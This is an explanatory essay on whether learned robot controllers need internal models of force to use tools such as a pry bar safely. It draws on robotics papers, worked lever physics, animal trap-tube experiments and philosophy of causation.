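# Do learned robot controllers need internal models of physical force to use tools safely?

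## Force, tools and learned robot controllers

A learned robot controller, which roboticists usually call a policy, is a program that turns observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into motor commands. It gets its parameters from data instead of from an engineer's equations. Laboratories have trained policies to pry open lids, plug in connectors, peel vegetables and wipe vases. These tasks all depend on force, but most policies do not command a specific force, and many receive no force measurements.

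Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. On the mechanism view, competent tool use requires representing the hidden causes, including force, that link an action to its effect. On the outcome view, a learned sensitivity to how actions change outcomes can be enough. The dispute concerns animals and people as much as machines. For a robot holding a pry bar, the answer also affects what an engineer has to check before anyone works next to it.

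### How a controller learns and what it sends to the motors

*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) describes robot learning as decision-making with incomplete information. The world's true state includes the robot's configuration, the objects around it and physical variables the robot may be unable to observe. The robot receives only observations. Its controller is a probability distribution over actions, written π(a | h, c), where a is the next action, h is the history of observations and actions, and c is the task, such as a written instruction. Contact force is part of the true state. If no sensor measures it, it can influence the controller only through its effects recorded in the history, such as a joint stopping short of its target or a sponge flattening.

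In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the controller's parameters until the demonstrated actions become likely given the same history. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, used this method with two cheap arms and about ten minutes of demonstrations, and reached 80–90% success on tasks such as slotting a battery into its holder. The method's known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation no demonstration covered, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

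Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a reward, a number that scores what happened, and the controller improves by trial and error. In *Learning Physical Interaction*, a survey of robot learning with touch and force, Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the method needs a very large number of trials and depends on carefully engineered rewards to prevent unintended physical behaviour. A careless reward can leave out force. For example, if the reward only counts pegs in holes, the robot scores as well for ramming a peg in as for sliding it in.

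A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned controller that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, usually several at a time. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) observe in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* that most VLAs are reactive, meaning that they map recent observations and the instruction to the next action with no explicit account of how a different action would have changed the result. A world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action, so a planner can compare several actions before the robot carries one out. Lu and colleagues use the name "world-action model" for systems that generate the predicted future and the action together. However, world models predict only the kind of data in their training sets, which for many recent models is video.

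Learned robot controllers usually output a position. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (Xie and Correll, 2025) reviewed 25 works on learned manipulation with touch or force sensing, and even among these, 64% of the policies output target positions for the gripper. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) likewise describes most policies as running on position-controlled arms. A second program, the low-level controller, then turns the target into motor effort. *URF* (2026) stresses that this second program applies the predicted action to the physical contact. The policy and the low-level controller often run at very different speeds. In *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a new target pose arrives 15 times a second and the low-level controller tracks it at 1,000 cycles a second, so about 67 cycles pass between targets.

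Many of these low-level programs use impedance control, which makes the robot respond to contact like a chosen spring, damper and mass. *IMPACT* (2026) gives a common form of the rule:

w = K·e − D·v

Here w is the wrench, which combines the force and torque acting at a point into six numbers. The gap between the target pose and the actual pose is e, the velocity of the gripper is v, and K and D are the stiffness and damping. In free air the gap closes and the force dies away. Against an obstacle the gap stays open, and the force is K times the gap. Hechtl, Blei and colleagues (2026) note in *Wrench-ACT* that most learned policies produce contact force only through this gap. Their own controller is unusual because its only command to the arm is a wrench.

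Zhao and colleagues collected their data by having an operator move a small leader arm, which a larger follower arm copied. When the follower met resistance, the operator could push the leader further, and the low-level controller converted the difference between the two arms' positions into force. The researchers trained the policy on the leader's positions because the follower's positions alone would not have captured the push. A policy that has never received a force reading can therefore reproduce a push by setting a target position beyond the surface.

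A policy that outputs poses can produce unbounded forces if the target pose lies inside an obstacle, according to *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026). On a real arm, either the motors reach their maximum effort or a force limit outside the learned controller stops the motion.

### One motion, many forces

For a simple elastic contact, force follows Hooke's law, F = k x, where x is the distance one body presses into another and k is the contact stiffness in newtons per metre. If an arm ends up 2 mm too low, it presses with 40 N against a hard contact of 20,000 N/m, but with 1 N against foam of 500 N/m. Pictures of the arm would look almost the same in both cases. Xie and Correll note more generally that small errors in position may lead to large errors in force when the system is stiff.

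These figures assume an arm rigid enough to reach its wrong position whatever lies in the way. With a softer low-level controller, the controller and the contact behave like two springs in a row and share the error. If the target lies a distance d below the surface and the controller has stiffness K, the arm settles at the depth x where the controller's push equals the resistance of the contact:

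K (d − x) = k x, and therefore F = K k d / (K + k)

With K at 1,000 N/m, the same 2 mm error produces 1.9 N against the hard contact and 0.7 N against the foam. The ratio between the two forces has fallen from 40:1 to less than 3:1, although the learned policy still outputs the same target. An engineer can therefore change the force by a factor of twenty without changing the policy. However, a soft arm is less accurate in position because it also gives way to its own joint friction and to the weight of whatever it carries.

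Differences between contacts aren't always visible. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) gives the example of a fridge door and a cabinet door, which can follow similar paths but need different forces because of friction or resistance that is difficult to see.

Damage also depends on contact area. A push of 50 N produces a pressure of 50 megapascals (MPa) through a tip of one square millimetre, but 0.5 MPa through a pad of one square centimetre. A sensor that measures total force reads 50 N in both cases.

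### A pry bar, worked through

A tool can multiply the force a robot applies. For example, a robot might hold a pry bar with the fulcrum 300 mm from its hand and 15 mm from the tip. If it pushes at the hand with 30 N, at right angles to the bar, the torque about the fulcrum is 30 N × 0.3 m = 9 N·m, so the force at the tip is 9 N·m / 0.015 m = 600 N. The fulcrum carries both loads and presses on the surface beneath it with 630 N, which may damage a worktop that would easily withstand the robot's 30 N push.

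Let the contact at the tip have a stiffness of 100,000 N/m. Under 600 N it gives by 6 mm, and the energy that it stores is

E = F² / 2k = 600² / 200,000 = 1.8 joules

Calculating the energy from the hand's movement gives the same figure. The hand moves 120 mm, twenty times as far as the tip, while its push rises from zero to 30 N, so it does ½ × 30 × 0.12 = 1.8 J of work. A stiffer contact produces more force for a given movement but stores less energy for a given force. At 600 N, a contact with a stiffness of 200,000 N/m would store only 0.9 J.

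When the load gives way, the contact releases that energy at once, about as much as a one-kilogram mass gains in falling 18 cm. If all of it went into a 50 g splinter, the splinter would leave at about 8.5 m/s. This is an upper bound, because the bar and the load take some of the energy. The policy updates its target 15 times a second, so a splinter moving at that speed could travel more than half a metre before the next command.

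The policy commands prying as a movement. With a low-level stiffness of 1,000 N/m at the hand, a push of 30 N requires a target 30 mm beyond the hand's current position. The hand has already travelled 120 mm, so the policy has to output a target 150 mm from the starting point. That command does not include the 600 N or the 1.8 J. After the release, the remaining 30 mm gap also drives the hand forward, and the motors can add up to 0.45 J.

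Two small changes show how much the result depends on conditions outside the command. If the contact at the tip is ten times softer, the same 120 mm of hand movement produces 60 N at the tip and only 3 N at the hand. The bar turns through the same angle, and a camera records much the same scene. If instead the fulcrum slips 15 mm towards the hand, the arms become 285 mm and 30 mm, and a 30 N push produces 285 N at the tip, less than half of what it did before. A force sensor at the wrist does not detect this change, because it reads about 30 N throughout the steady push with either fulcrum position, until the load gives way.

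### What a camera, an animal and a sensor can register

Writers on tool use often call force unobservable. For a camera, this means that a single image does not determine how large the force is, just as it does not determine mass or friction. But force leaves visible traces, such as a bent blade or a dented cushion, and experience makes it possible to estimate force from appearance. According to studies that Tristram and colleagues cite, people use an object's appearance to anticipate its weight and scale the force of the first lift, then use what they see during the lift to correct a wrong guess. For example, an empty suitcase that looks full comes up too fast at first.

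Unlike a camera, an animal has force sensors in its own body. In humans, according to Xie and Correll, Golgi tendon organs respond to tension in the tendons, muscle spindles respond to stretch, and four types of receptor in the skin respond to pressure, skin stretch and vibration, in one type up to about 1,500 Hz. An ape that pulls on a stick therefore feels the pull, but it cannot directly observe the force at the far end of the stick, or the force in another ape's hand when it learns by watching. It is fair to call those two forces "unobservable", but misleading to apply the word to the effort of the ape's own arm.

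A robot can carry a comparable instrument. Shan and colleagues describe the usual six-axis sensor, which sits at the wrist and contains a slightly elastic metal structure. When a load bends or twists this structure, strain gauges convert the deformation into electrical signals, which a calibration turns into a wrench. Other robots measure torque inside each joint, or estimate the load from motor currents and how far a joint lags behind its target. Any of these methods provides a measurement of force at the robot's own wrist or joints, although a learning system normally has to correct it first for the weight of the gripper and the tool.

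The sensor still measures only at its own location. Contact signals reach it through the tool, so its readings depend on the mechanical connection in between. With the pry bar, the wrist sensor measures the 30 N push but not the fulcrum's position along the bar, which the camera may show without measuring the push. Calculating the 600 N force requires combining the push with the fulcrum's position (30 × 300 / 15). The disagreement about internal models is largely about whether anything inside a competent controller does this, and in what form.

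### What people mean by an "internal model"

The term has at least three meanings, and arguments about robots slide easily from one to another.

In the strictest sense, an internal model is a set of explicit equations. A program with such a model has a variable for each lever arm and computes the force at the tip with the formula above. Low-level controllers often contain explicit models. Shan and colleagues give the standard equation of motion for a robot arm, in which inertia, velocity effects and gravity balance the motor torque and the torque from outside contact. An explicit model may well be wrong, for example because somebody entered the wrong mass for the gripper, but an engineer can find the number and correct it.

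A trained neural network may represent force in its internal state, spread over many numbers rather than held in one labelled variable. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity out of another model's frozen internal state. Tristram and colleagues froze large vision and robot models, gave them video of manipulation, and trained a probe without hidden layers to predict the force, in newtons, that a sensor had recorded at the same time. A successful probe shows that a model encodes force, but not that the model's predictions or actions depend on it. A controller might encode a nail's resistance as a by-product of recognising its size, yet push equally hard on every nail. To test whether the controller uses force, a researcher needs to intervene by overwriting the part of the internal state that represents it and checking whether the robot pushes differently.

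In the weakest sense, a controller has an internal model of force if it tends to respond correctly to force. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes such a controller. Its developers trained it in simulation on three simple objects, a spring, a plane and a rail. They gave it the recent history of the robot's own state but no direct measurement of force or of the shape of the surroundings. In box lifting, it kept the contact force below the set threshold where the comparison controller failed. When following a rough surface, it stayed below a reference of 10 N. When inserting a peg with 0.02 mm of clearance, it more than halved the average estimated contact force, and success on the real robot rose from at most 22% to between 36% and 58%. These results show that the controller tends to respond correctly to force, but they leave open whether its network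 also encodes force. It could, because a joint's lag behind its target carries information about the load on the joint. Xie and Correll similarly call a position policy that responds to force feedback an implicit force controller, highly specialised to its task.

On the mechanism view, the controller must encode force, or something that does the same job, and use it, but it need not contain equations. On the outcome view, a disposition to apply suitable force is enough, at least if it persists when the tool or the material changes. One person may deny that a robot has a model of force because it contains no physics formula, while another says it has one because it handles eggs gently. These two people may not disagree about any fact.

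### Succeeding, acting safely and showing it

The question in dispute also changes with the purpose: it can be what a controller needs to succeed at a task, what it needs to act safely, or what people need to show that it is safe.

Task success is the easiest standard to measure and the least demanding. People whose fingertips are under local anaesthetic lose much of their dexterity, but Xie and Correll report that they can eventually complete the task using vision and the sense of their own limbs. Zhao and colleagues reached their success rates without a force sensor. They explain that predicting how a plastic lid deforms when a robot finger pries it open takes complicated physics, whereas a policy only has to react to where the lid and the cup are.

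How well a success rate reflects safe use of force depends on the task. In one test by Hechtl and colleagues, a robot drew a line on paper that lay on a cardboard box. The pen did not write with too little pressure and punctured the cardboard with too much, so the robot had to keep the force within a range to succeed. Prying out a nail requires a minimum force, but success sets no maximum. A nail that comes out under 600 N counts the same as one that comes out under 900 N, although the second stores more than twice the energy if the stiffness is the same. In tasks like this, a controller can succeed every time while regularly using unsafe force.

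To act safely, a controller has to keep force, pressure and released energy within limits that depend on the objects and people nearby, whether or not its attempt succeeds. Little has been published on this. Xie and Correll reviewed 25 works on touch or force and found the size of the forces in the tasks stated in only seven. They had to estimate the order of magnitude for the rest.

People may need a model of force to show that a controller is safe, even if the controller doesn't need one to be safe. The reflex controller above kept its forces low on the tasks its developers tried, but anyone who wants to rely on it with another material needs a reason to expect the same there. That reason might come from tests on the new material, from knowledge of what the network encodes and uses, or from a limit outside the network that holds whatever the network does. All three require some physics.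 For example, with the pry bar described here, a 50 N limit at the wrist permits 1,000 N at the tip, so whoever sets the limit has to know the lever ratio, even if the controller works without it.

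## The argument that tool users must represent hidden forces

Whoever sets a force limit for the pry bar has to know its lever ratio. On the mechanism view, whoever pushes the bar has to represent something similar. The argument for this rests on new situations, because anybody can repeat a practised movement without knowing why it works:

1. A tool user who tracks only appearances will fail when a new problem looks different but works the same way, and also when it looks the same but works differently.
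2. People often cope with both kinds of change.
3. So people represent something about the problem that isn't visible.

A person who has opened crates with a steel pry bar can usually open one with a garden spade. They would expect a rubber bar of the same shape and colour as the pry bar to fail, at least after picking it up.

The argument concludes only that tool users must represent something invisible, which is a weaker claim than the mechanism view. That something might be force, but it might also be solidity, weight or the remembered effort of an earlier push. The argument also depends on what counts as an appearance. A user who tracks only appearances will often fail if these are limited to shape and colour, but may succeed at many tasks if they include how a bar bends, how a load moves and how hard the hand has to work. Researchers who agree on what an animal did often disagree about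 what it represented because they define appearances differently.

### Povinelli, Osiurak and Wolff

Daniel Povinelli, who ran a chimpanzee laboratory at the University of Louisiana, is the best-known advocate of the idea that only people think about unobservable causes. He set it out with Penn and Holyoak in 2008, and *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences* (Povinelli and Henley, 2020) restates it. On this account, animals have rich and lasting representations of relations they can perceive, such as the fact that a hook behind the food brings the food closer. People can also group events by an abstract role, using concepts such as weight, force and gravity. For example, a person can treat a tiring lift, a dent in a cushion and a loud thud as effects of weight, even though they look nothing alike.

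This supports the mechanism view less than it seems to. Povinelli's chimpanzees were expert at hooking, raking, crushing and cracking things, and he and Henley attributed all of that skill to relations the animals could perceive. If they are right, a concept of force distinguishes human thinking, but an animal can use tools well without one.

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, and his colleagues hold that people solve physical problems, including how to use tools, by technical reasoning, which draws on non-verbal knowledge of physical principles acquired by handling objects. In their account, a person simulates a mechanical action, such as levering or cutting, and the simulation then constrains how the body moves. *Learning versus reasoning to use tools in children* (Fournier, Beck and colleagues, 2021), a study from Osiurak's group, contrasts this with cued learning, such as learning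 that the red button turns on the television. That link is arbitrary, since the blue button could have done the same job. But someone who understands, even implicitly, that lowering the arm of a lemon squeezer squeezes the lemon can apply the same principle to a different device.

Force is most central to theories that treat causation as a physical process connecting cause and effect. McCormack, Hoerl and Butterfill describe two such theories in *Tool Use and Causal Cognition*. Shultz argued in 1982 that children judge what caused what from a grasp of "force transmission". Wolff argued in 2007 that people's most basic understanding of causes comes from how forces work in mechanical interactions. On these theories, a person understands why the pry bar lifts the lid by representing a push that travels from the handle, around the fulcrum, to the tip. Woodward, by contrast, defines a cause by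 what would happen to the effect if somebody intervened on the cause, which doesn't require knowing what connects the two.

Gärdenfors and Lombard make an evolutionary version of the argument in *Technology led to more abstract causal reasoning* (2020). They argue that a growing reliance on technology enabled some early humans, unlike other primates, to reason about the forces in a causal process. Their examples are throwing spears, bows and poisoned arrows.

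### The trap tube

Much of the animal evidence comes from one apparatus. Experimenters place a piece of food inside a clear horizontal tube, beside a hole in the tube's floor that leads into a closed trap, and give the animal a stick. If the animal inserts the stick at the end farther from the food, it pushes the food away from the trap and out of the tube, but if it uses the nearer end, it pushes the food into the trap.

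Few animals learn to solve the trap-tube task. Across two studies, three of nine chimpanzees performed above chance. The one capuchin monkey that solved it reliably seems to have followed a rule of inserting the stick at the end farther from the food. When experimenters moved the trap away from the middle so that the rule no longer worked, the monkey succeeded on only 20% of trials. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Horner and Whiten (2007) found that two of six young chimpanzees developed a successful strategy, but saw no sign that either represented how the trap worked. Three- and four-year-old children also found the task difficult.

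The inverted-trap test was meant to show whether an animal understands the trap or only follows a rule about where to insert the stick. Experimenters turn the tube over so that the trap sits above the food and can't catch it. An animal that understands the trap should then stop favoring one end. Megan, the only chimpanzee in Povinelli's laboratory to solve the original problem, still inserted the stick at the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 trials. Povinelli's group concluded that she had never understood what the trap did.

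Adult humans behave in much the same way. In one experiment, ten undergraduates pushed sweets out of similar tubes and avoided every working trap. When the trap was inverted, and so harmless, and the sweet lay nearer to one end, they still inserted the stick at the far end on 36 of 40 trials. The students surely understood holes. The likely reason for their choice is distance, because pushing from the far end gives the sweet the shortest way out. They showed the same preference in tubes with no trap (16 of 20 trials), and it disappeared when the sweet lay in the middle of a tube with harmless traps (10 of 20). Their apparent avoidance of the inverted trap is therefore probably a habit of pushing the sweet out the shorter way.

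In a related test, most people avoided a harmless hole. Nineteen students saw drawings of two rakes on a table, one of them on a side with a hole that could not catch the food. Depending on the hole's position, 15 or 16 students chose the other rake, and most explained that this made losing the food less likely. In *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, a review of the animal work, Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) identify the underlying fault in the inverted-trap test. An animal loses nothing by continuing to avoid the trap, so one that understands it has no reason to stop.

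Failure on the original task is also hard to interpret, because small changes to the apparatus make it much easier. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *How great apes perform on a modified trap tube task*, gave ten apes a tube wide enough that they could rake the food towards them instead of pushing it away. Nine preferred to rake. Three learned the task and, unlike Megan, avoided the trap only when it worked. All three failed when they had to push the food out, as in the original test. By the mechanism view's criterion, this failure is evidence that they did not understand the trap, since it worked exactly as before. But they may have failed because pushing food away is awkward for an ape.

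*Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task* (2008) reports a similar effect of layout. When twenty chimpanzees had to choose between two rakes already in position, they performed at chance in their first ten trials. According to Seed and colleagues, 80% raked from the correct side on the first trial when they had a single tool to place themselves. In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues let chimpanzees move the food with their fingers, and all eight learned to avoid the trap within 40 to 100 trials. A tool user may therefore represent how a trap works and still fail because operating the tool takes up too much of its attention.

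### Changing the mechanics while keeping the cue

A better test penalizes the wrong response and removes familiar cues. Seed and her colleagues built one for rooks, which don't usually use tools in the wild. They used a tube with two traps. A black disc closed the bottom of the working trap, so food that fell in was lost. The other trap was harmless because it either had a disc across the top, so food slid over it, or had no disc, so food fell through and the bird could eat it. Seven of eight rooks learned to pull the food away from the working trap, in 30 to 140 trials.

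A bird could have done this by avoiding any trap with a disc at the bottom. The experimenters therefore combined the two harmless traps in a single tube and set it up in two ways. In one version they plugged the ends of the tube, so the bird could get the food only by letting it fall through the open hole. In the other they lowered the tube onto the shelf, so the bird had to slide the food over the disc because it could not reach anything that fell through the hole. Both versions contained the same familiar disc, but the bird had to pull the food away from it in the first and towards it in the second, so no fixed reaction to the disc could solve both.

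The experimenters later gave chimpanzees and young children an equivalent box, which they operated with their fingers. The results were as follows.

| Subjects | Learned to avoid the working trap | Then passed both changed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 7 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| Chimpanzees | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Children aged 2½ and 3½ | 12 of 16 | 11 of 12 |

Most animals that mastered the first problem could not solve the changed ones, while nearly all the children who mastered it could. The mechanism view predicts this pattern if children represent solid barriers and open holes, and most rooks and chimpanzees rely on something narrower. But there were exceptions, and a single successful rook is enough to show that the ability is not exclusively human.

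Other transfer tests gave mixed results. Chimpanzees with experience of the two-trap box quickly solved a new version that differed in size, shape, colour and material, whereas all but one of the inexperienced chimpanzees failed to solve it within 150 trials. Three of six New Caledonian crows learned the two-trap problem and then solved a trap table that looked quite different. But in *Tubes, tables and traps*, Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares found that great apes could solve a tube and a table that worked the same way, but found no evidence that success with one helped with the other.

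Later work has also weakened some of Povinelli's negative results. His chimpanzees failed to avoid a broken tool when its two pieces lay in line, although they had seen that it was broken. In *Chimpanzee 'folk physics'* (2012), some chimpanzees chose correctly even when they had to infer where the broken tool lay.

All of these tests concern whether food will fall or whether two pieces are joined, and none of them measures force. A rook has to find out whether a disc will hold the food up, not how hard it can press on the disc. Success would suggest that an animal represents solidity or support, but the animal could still have no idea how a force changes along a lever.

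### Weight, ropes and what no test can show

Experiments on weight bear more directly on force. In one experiment reviewed by Seed and colleagues, the experimenter hid food in one of two cups on a balance beam, then let go of the beam. It tipped, and chimpanzees chose the lower cup. In a control condition, the beam stayed level until the experimenter pushed one side down. The movement and final position were the same, but the chimpanzees chose at chance. They seem to have treated the tilt as evidence of food only when the food could have caused it.

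In another experiment, chimpanzees had to find juice in one of five opaque bottles. When the full bottle was the heavy one, they soon learned to open it first. When all five weighed the same and a colour marked the juice, the same animals kept opening bottles at random, although the colour was just as reliable. A simple preference for weight doesn't explain this difference, because in a separate test, where neither weight nor colour had any causal connection with the reward, apes learned about weight no faster than about colour.

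An experiment with broken strings gave a similar result. Eight of twelve chimpanzees and bonobos learned to pull an intact string instead of a broken one. In a covered version, the experimenters hid the middle of the strings under a lid and stuck an intact and a broken piece of string on top, directly above the matching strings. None of the twelve learned to use these pieces as a guide in 100 trials. Half of the animals did the covered version first, and the order made no difference. An animal that learned only from appearances should have found the covered version about as easy as the open one. Seed and colleagues conclude that apes and some birds have "structural knowledge" of functional properties such as solidity and weight. They describe this knowledge as more abstract than a visual cue but not dependent on symbols or language.

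Povinelli and Henley accept that apes respond more readily to effort than to an arbitrary colour. But apes have lifted food all their lives, and evolution may have prepared them to notice how hard an object is to move. Povinelli and Henley see this response as sensitivity to a quantity apes can perceive, which requires no concept of weight.

They make the same argument about their own experiment on the transfer of force. Seven chimpanzees had to drag a block with food on it towards them, using a rope that the experimenter had laid around a peg on the block. When the rope was a closed loop, pulling on any part of it eventually moved the block, and the chimpanzees succeeded on every trial. When the rope was untied, pulling one end drew the other end around the peg and out of reach, so the chimpanzees had to hold both ends.

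Two of the seven chimpanzees succeeded with the untied rope on the first trial and one on the second, and by the fourth trial five had worked out what to do. Megan, who had solved the trap tube years before, was one of the other two. Povinelli and Henley think the five needed only to notice that pulling one length of rope left the block where it was and pulling two brought it closer, which doesn't require understanding how a rope transmits force.

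They then draw a much broader conclusion, that no task in which an animal handles objects and a researcher records how quickly it succeeds can prove that the animal has a concept of force. They argue that an animal can make sense of a task only if the task resembles something in its experience. Those perceptible similarities may then explain its success, even if it gets everything right on the first trial.

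This is a fair objection to anyone who infers a concept from success. However, it also damages the argument for the mechanism view, which assumes that a user who tracks only appearances will fail at some task. If perceptible relations can explain every success, including a flawless first attempt, and no limit is stated, then the first premise no longer predicts anything. Povinelli and Henley acknowledge this gap and ask for independent evidence of what reasoning from perception can't do, or of what a concept of force adds. Without that evidence, people's success in similar tasks proves no more than the chimpanzees' does. Fragaszy and Mangalam (2020), in *Folk Physics in the Twenty-first Century*, go further and trace Povinelli's whole contrast to a Cartesian view of knowledge.

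### Evidence from brain damage and imaging

A different kind of evidence comes from apraxia, in which brain damage leaves a person unable to carry out skilled actions although the muscles still work. Some patients with damage to the left side of the brain can no longer use everyday tools such as a hammer. The same patients also tend to fail at mechanical problems with tools they have never seen. A loss of stored movements for each tool can't explain this second failure, because they can have no stored movement for a tool that is new to them. Fournier and colleagues report that both difficulties are associated with damage to the left inferior parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, particularly to a region called area PF.

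After several weeks of retraining, patients can use particular tools again, but they do not improve with tools outside the training. They can still learn which action goes with which object, but they seem to have lost the ability to apply a solution to a new case. This is the best human evidence for the mechanism view, because it separates two abilities that normally occur together. McCormack and colleagues describe a further separation reported by Goldenberg. Some of his patients could use familiar tools to some extent but could not see how a new one would work, while others had mainly lost the familiar uses but kept some ability to solve mechanical problems.

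Brain imaging points to the same region. In one experiment, 34 people worked out how to move a cube trapped in a glass box and then chose a suitable tool. In a second, 35 people solved physical problems without tools, such as problems about pouring water, and chose endings for cartoon stories that depended on physical events. The left area PF was active in all these tasks. It was not active when the second group solved abstract pattern puzzles, and it was no more active when a story also required inferring someone's intention.

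Imaging shows that a region is active during physical reasoning, but the reasoning might not depend on that region. Studying brain damage comes closer to an intervention, since loss of the region is associated with loss of the ability. Neither method shows what the reasoning consists of. Area PF might support a representation of force, a simulation of moving objects, or a large store of learned associations about what happens when things touch. The imaging researchers list associative learning as a possibility they have not excluded.

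In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, grants that Osiurak's group offers a way to distinguish technical reasoning, which involves unobservable entities such as forces, from associative learning, which links observable events. But she finds it unclear how technical reasoning differs from reasoning in general. It could be a special process or ordinary reasoning applied to physical objects. A dedicated brain region doesn't show which, because specialised tissue can carry out a general process. She also warns against generalising from Western participants. Children in Vanuatu copy the useless steps in a demonstration more faithfully than American children do, so people may not apply technical reasoning to the same extent everywhere.

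Osiurak's group had already run an experiment that tried to separate reasoning from learning. Fournier and colleagues gave 216 children aged 3 to 9 a ball in an upright maze. At one point the child had to choose between a tool that slid a platform and a tool that turned it, and the wrong choice sent the ball out at the side. One group saw a picture indicating the right tool but not the mechanism, a second saw the mechanism but no picture, and a third saw both. Both groups with the picture did better than the group that saw only the mechanism. The researchers conclude that children can use either strategy, depending on the information they have, and that they may be inclined to reason about the mechanism even when a picture would be enough.

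The separation is incomplete because there were only two mazes and each child encountered each one twelve times, so a child who saw the mechanism could have remembered which tool went with which maze. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that children in earlier work found such details very hard to learn. The patients who relearn trained tools without transferring that learning to other tools are stronger evidence that technical reasoning is more than association. The group's best evidence that it also differs from general reasoning is that pattern puzzles did not activate area PF in the imaging studies, but Heyes's point about specialised tissue applies directly to this result.

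The mechanism view, however, does not depend much on whether the process is a dedicated faculty, because ordinary reasoning could represent force equally well.

### Which changes should cause failure

Seed and colleagues list signs that distinguish structural knowledge from a response to appearances, and most of them apply to any tool user, including a robot. A user with structural knowledge should cope when only the look of a tool changes. It should respond differently to a barrier that looks the same but is made of flimsy material. If it has learned about a barrier by sight, it should also be able to find and avoid it by touch in the dark. A user that relies on appearances should do badly in all three cases.

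For force, the first thing to vary is resistance. In the worked example with the pry bar, the hand's target is 150 mm beyond its starting point and the low-level stiffness is 1,000 N/m. If the load becomes ten times stiffer but looks the same, its stiffness at the hand rises from 250 to 2,500 N/m. The same command then produces 107 N at the hand instead of 30 N, and about 2,140 N at the tip instead of 600 N. A controller that repeats the movement because the scene looks the same will press more than three times as hard.

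This comparison is fair only if the user can detect the change. Even a person who understands levers perfectly would make the same mistake without any sign that the load was stiffer. The experimenter should therefore provide that information in an unfamiliar form, for instance by letting the user press on the load with a finger before picking up the bar. A user that represents resistance can apply what it felt to the lever, but one that has only learned which movement suits which scene cannot. The wrong response must also have a bad consequence, as the inverted trap showed. The first attempt counts most, because later success could come from ordinary learning. In prying, the first attempt is also the one that matters for safety, since a splinter can fly off before the user has had a chance to learn.

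A user might get round this by feeling the load during the push and stopping at a familiar effort. A test can detect this by changing how much force the same effort produces at the tip. Suppose the fulcrum moves 7.5 mm towards the tip, in plain view. The arms of the lever are now 307.5 mm and 7.5 mm, so it multiplies force by 41 instead of 20, and the familiar 30 N at the hand produces 1,230 N at the tip instead of 600 N. A user that represents how force travels along the bar should push with about 15 N on the first attempt, while one that doesn't should push with 30 N, unless its training included fulcrums in that position.

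## The argument that knowing what actions change is enough

A tool user could pass the fulcrum test without any concept of force. If it has pushed bars with the fulcrum in many positions and noticed what happened each time, it may have learned how the result depends on the push and the fulcrum's position together. On the outcome view, competent tool use can rest on this kind of knowledge. McCormack and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher John Campbell, in which someone learns that a gadget opens a set of curtains and can then work the curtains without knowing anything about the machinery in between.

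It is easy to accept that knowing what actions change is enough for handling curtains, but harder for using a pry bar, where the user also has to choose how hard to push. Defenders of the outcome view therefore have to explain what knowing what an action changes involves, and which situations that knowledge covers.

### Causes as handles

James Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, defines causes by what they allow someone to change. X causes Y if some intervention on X, with no other interference, would change Y in at least some circumstances. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. It also completely determines X, overriding whatever normally does.

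A barometer shows why the definition needs this restriction. Its reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* suggests setting the needle by hand to positions chosen by a randomising device. The needle's position is then unrelated to whether a storm follows, so it doesn't cause storms. A drop in air pressure also moves the needle, but it isn't an intervention on the needle, because it affects the storm by a route that doesn't pass through the needle.

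The definition does not mention force, and Woodward argues that a causal relation neither requires a transfer of force nor consists in one. When lactose reaches the bacterium *E. coli*, it disables an agent that was blocking production of the enzyme that digests lactose. Lactose thus causes the enzyme to appear without any force or energy passing between them. In billiards, force passes from the cue stick to the cue ball and on to the eight ball, and so does some blue chalk dust. Someone could recognise that force is being transmitted and still not know that the way the stick strikes the cue ball determines whether the eight ball drops, while the chalk makes no difference.

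Woodward applies the same point to pushing food out of a tube. Force passes from the stick to the food whichever way the animal pushes, so an animal whose only rule was to transmit force to the food would not know which end to use or how rigid the stick must be. This is a serious objection to the idea that a concept of force is what makes a tool user competent, but it applies only to a user who has the concept and nothing more. Someone who can work out that 30 N at the hand becomes 600 N at the tip already knows the kind of dependence Woodward asks for.

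Woodward doesn't dismiss mechanisms either. He thinks that knowing a mechanism means knowing, in finer detail, what would happen if somebody changed the steps between cause and effect. Young children can work out such steps from interventions alone. In one experiment, a switch controlled two interlocking gears, A and B, and somebody could remove either gear while the switch was off. With B removed, A still turned when the switch came on, but with A removed, B did not. The children concluded that A moved B. According to Woodward, they could not have learned this from information about how force was transmitted, because that information did not distinguish between the possible arrangements.

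### Watching and trying

Observing what follows an action can lead to very different conclusions about its effects than trying the action. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happened, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody makes X happen.

Suppose a worker pries open 200 tins, half with steel lids and half with brittle plastic lids of the same colour. The worker taps each lid to hear what it is made of, then pushes hard on 90 of the steel lids and 10 of the plastic ones, and gently on the rest. The steel lids never crack, but the plastic ones crack under 80% of hard pushes and 10% of gentle ones. The second column below shows the result, and the third shows what would happen if the worker chose each push by flipping a coin.

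| Push | Lids cracked when the worker chooses | Lids cracked when a coin chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 8 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Gentle | 9 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

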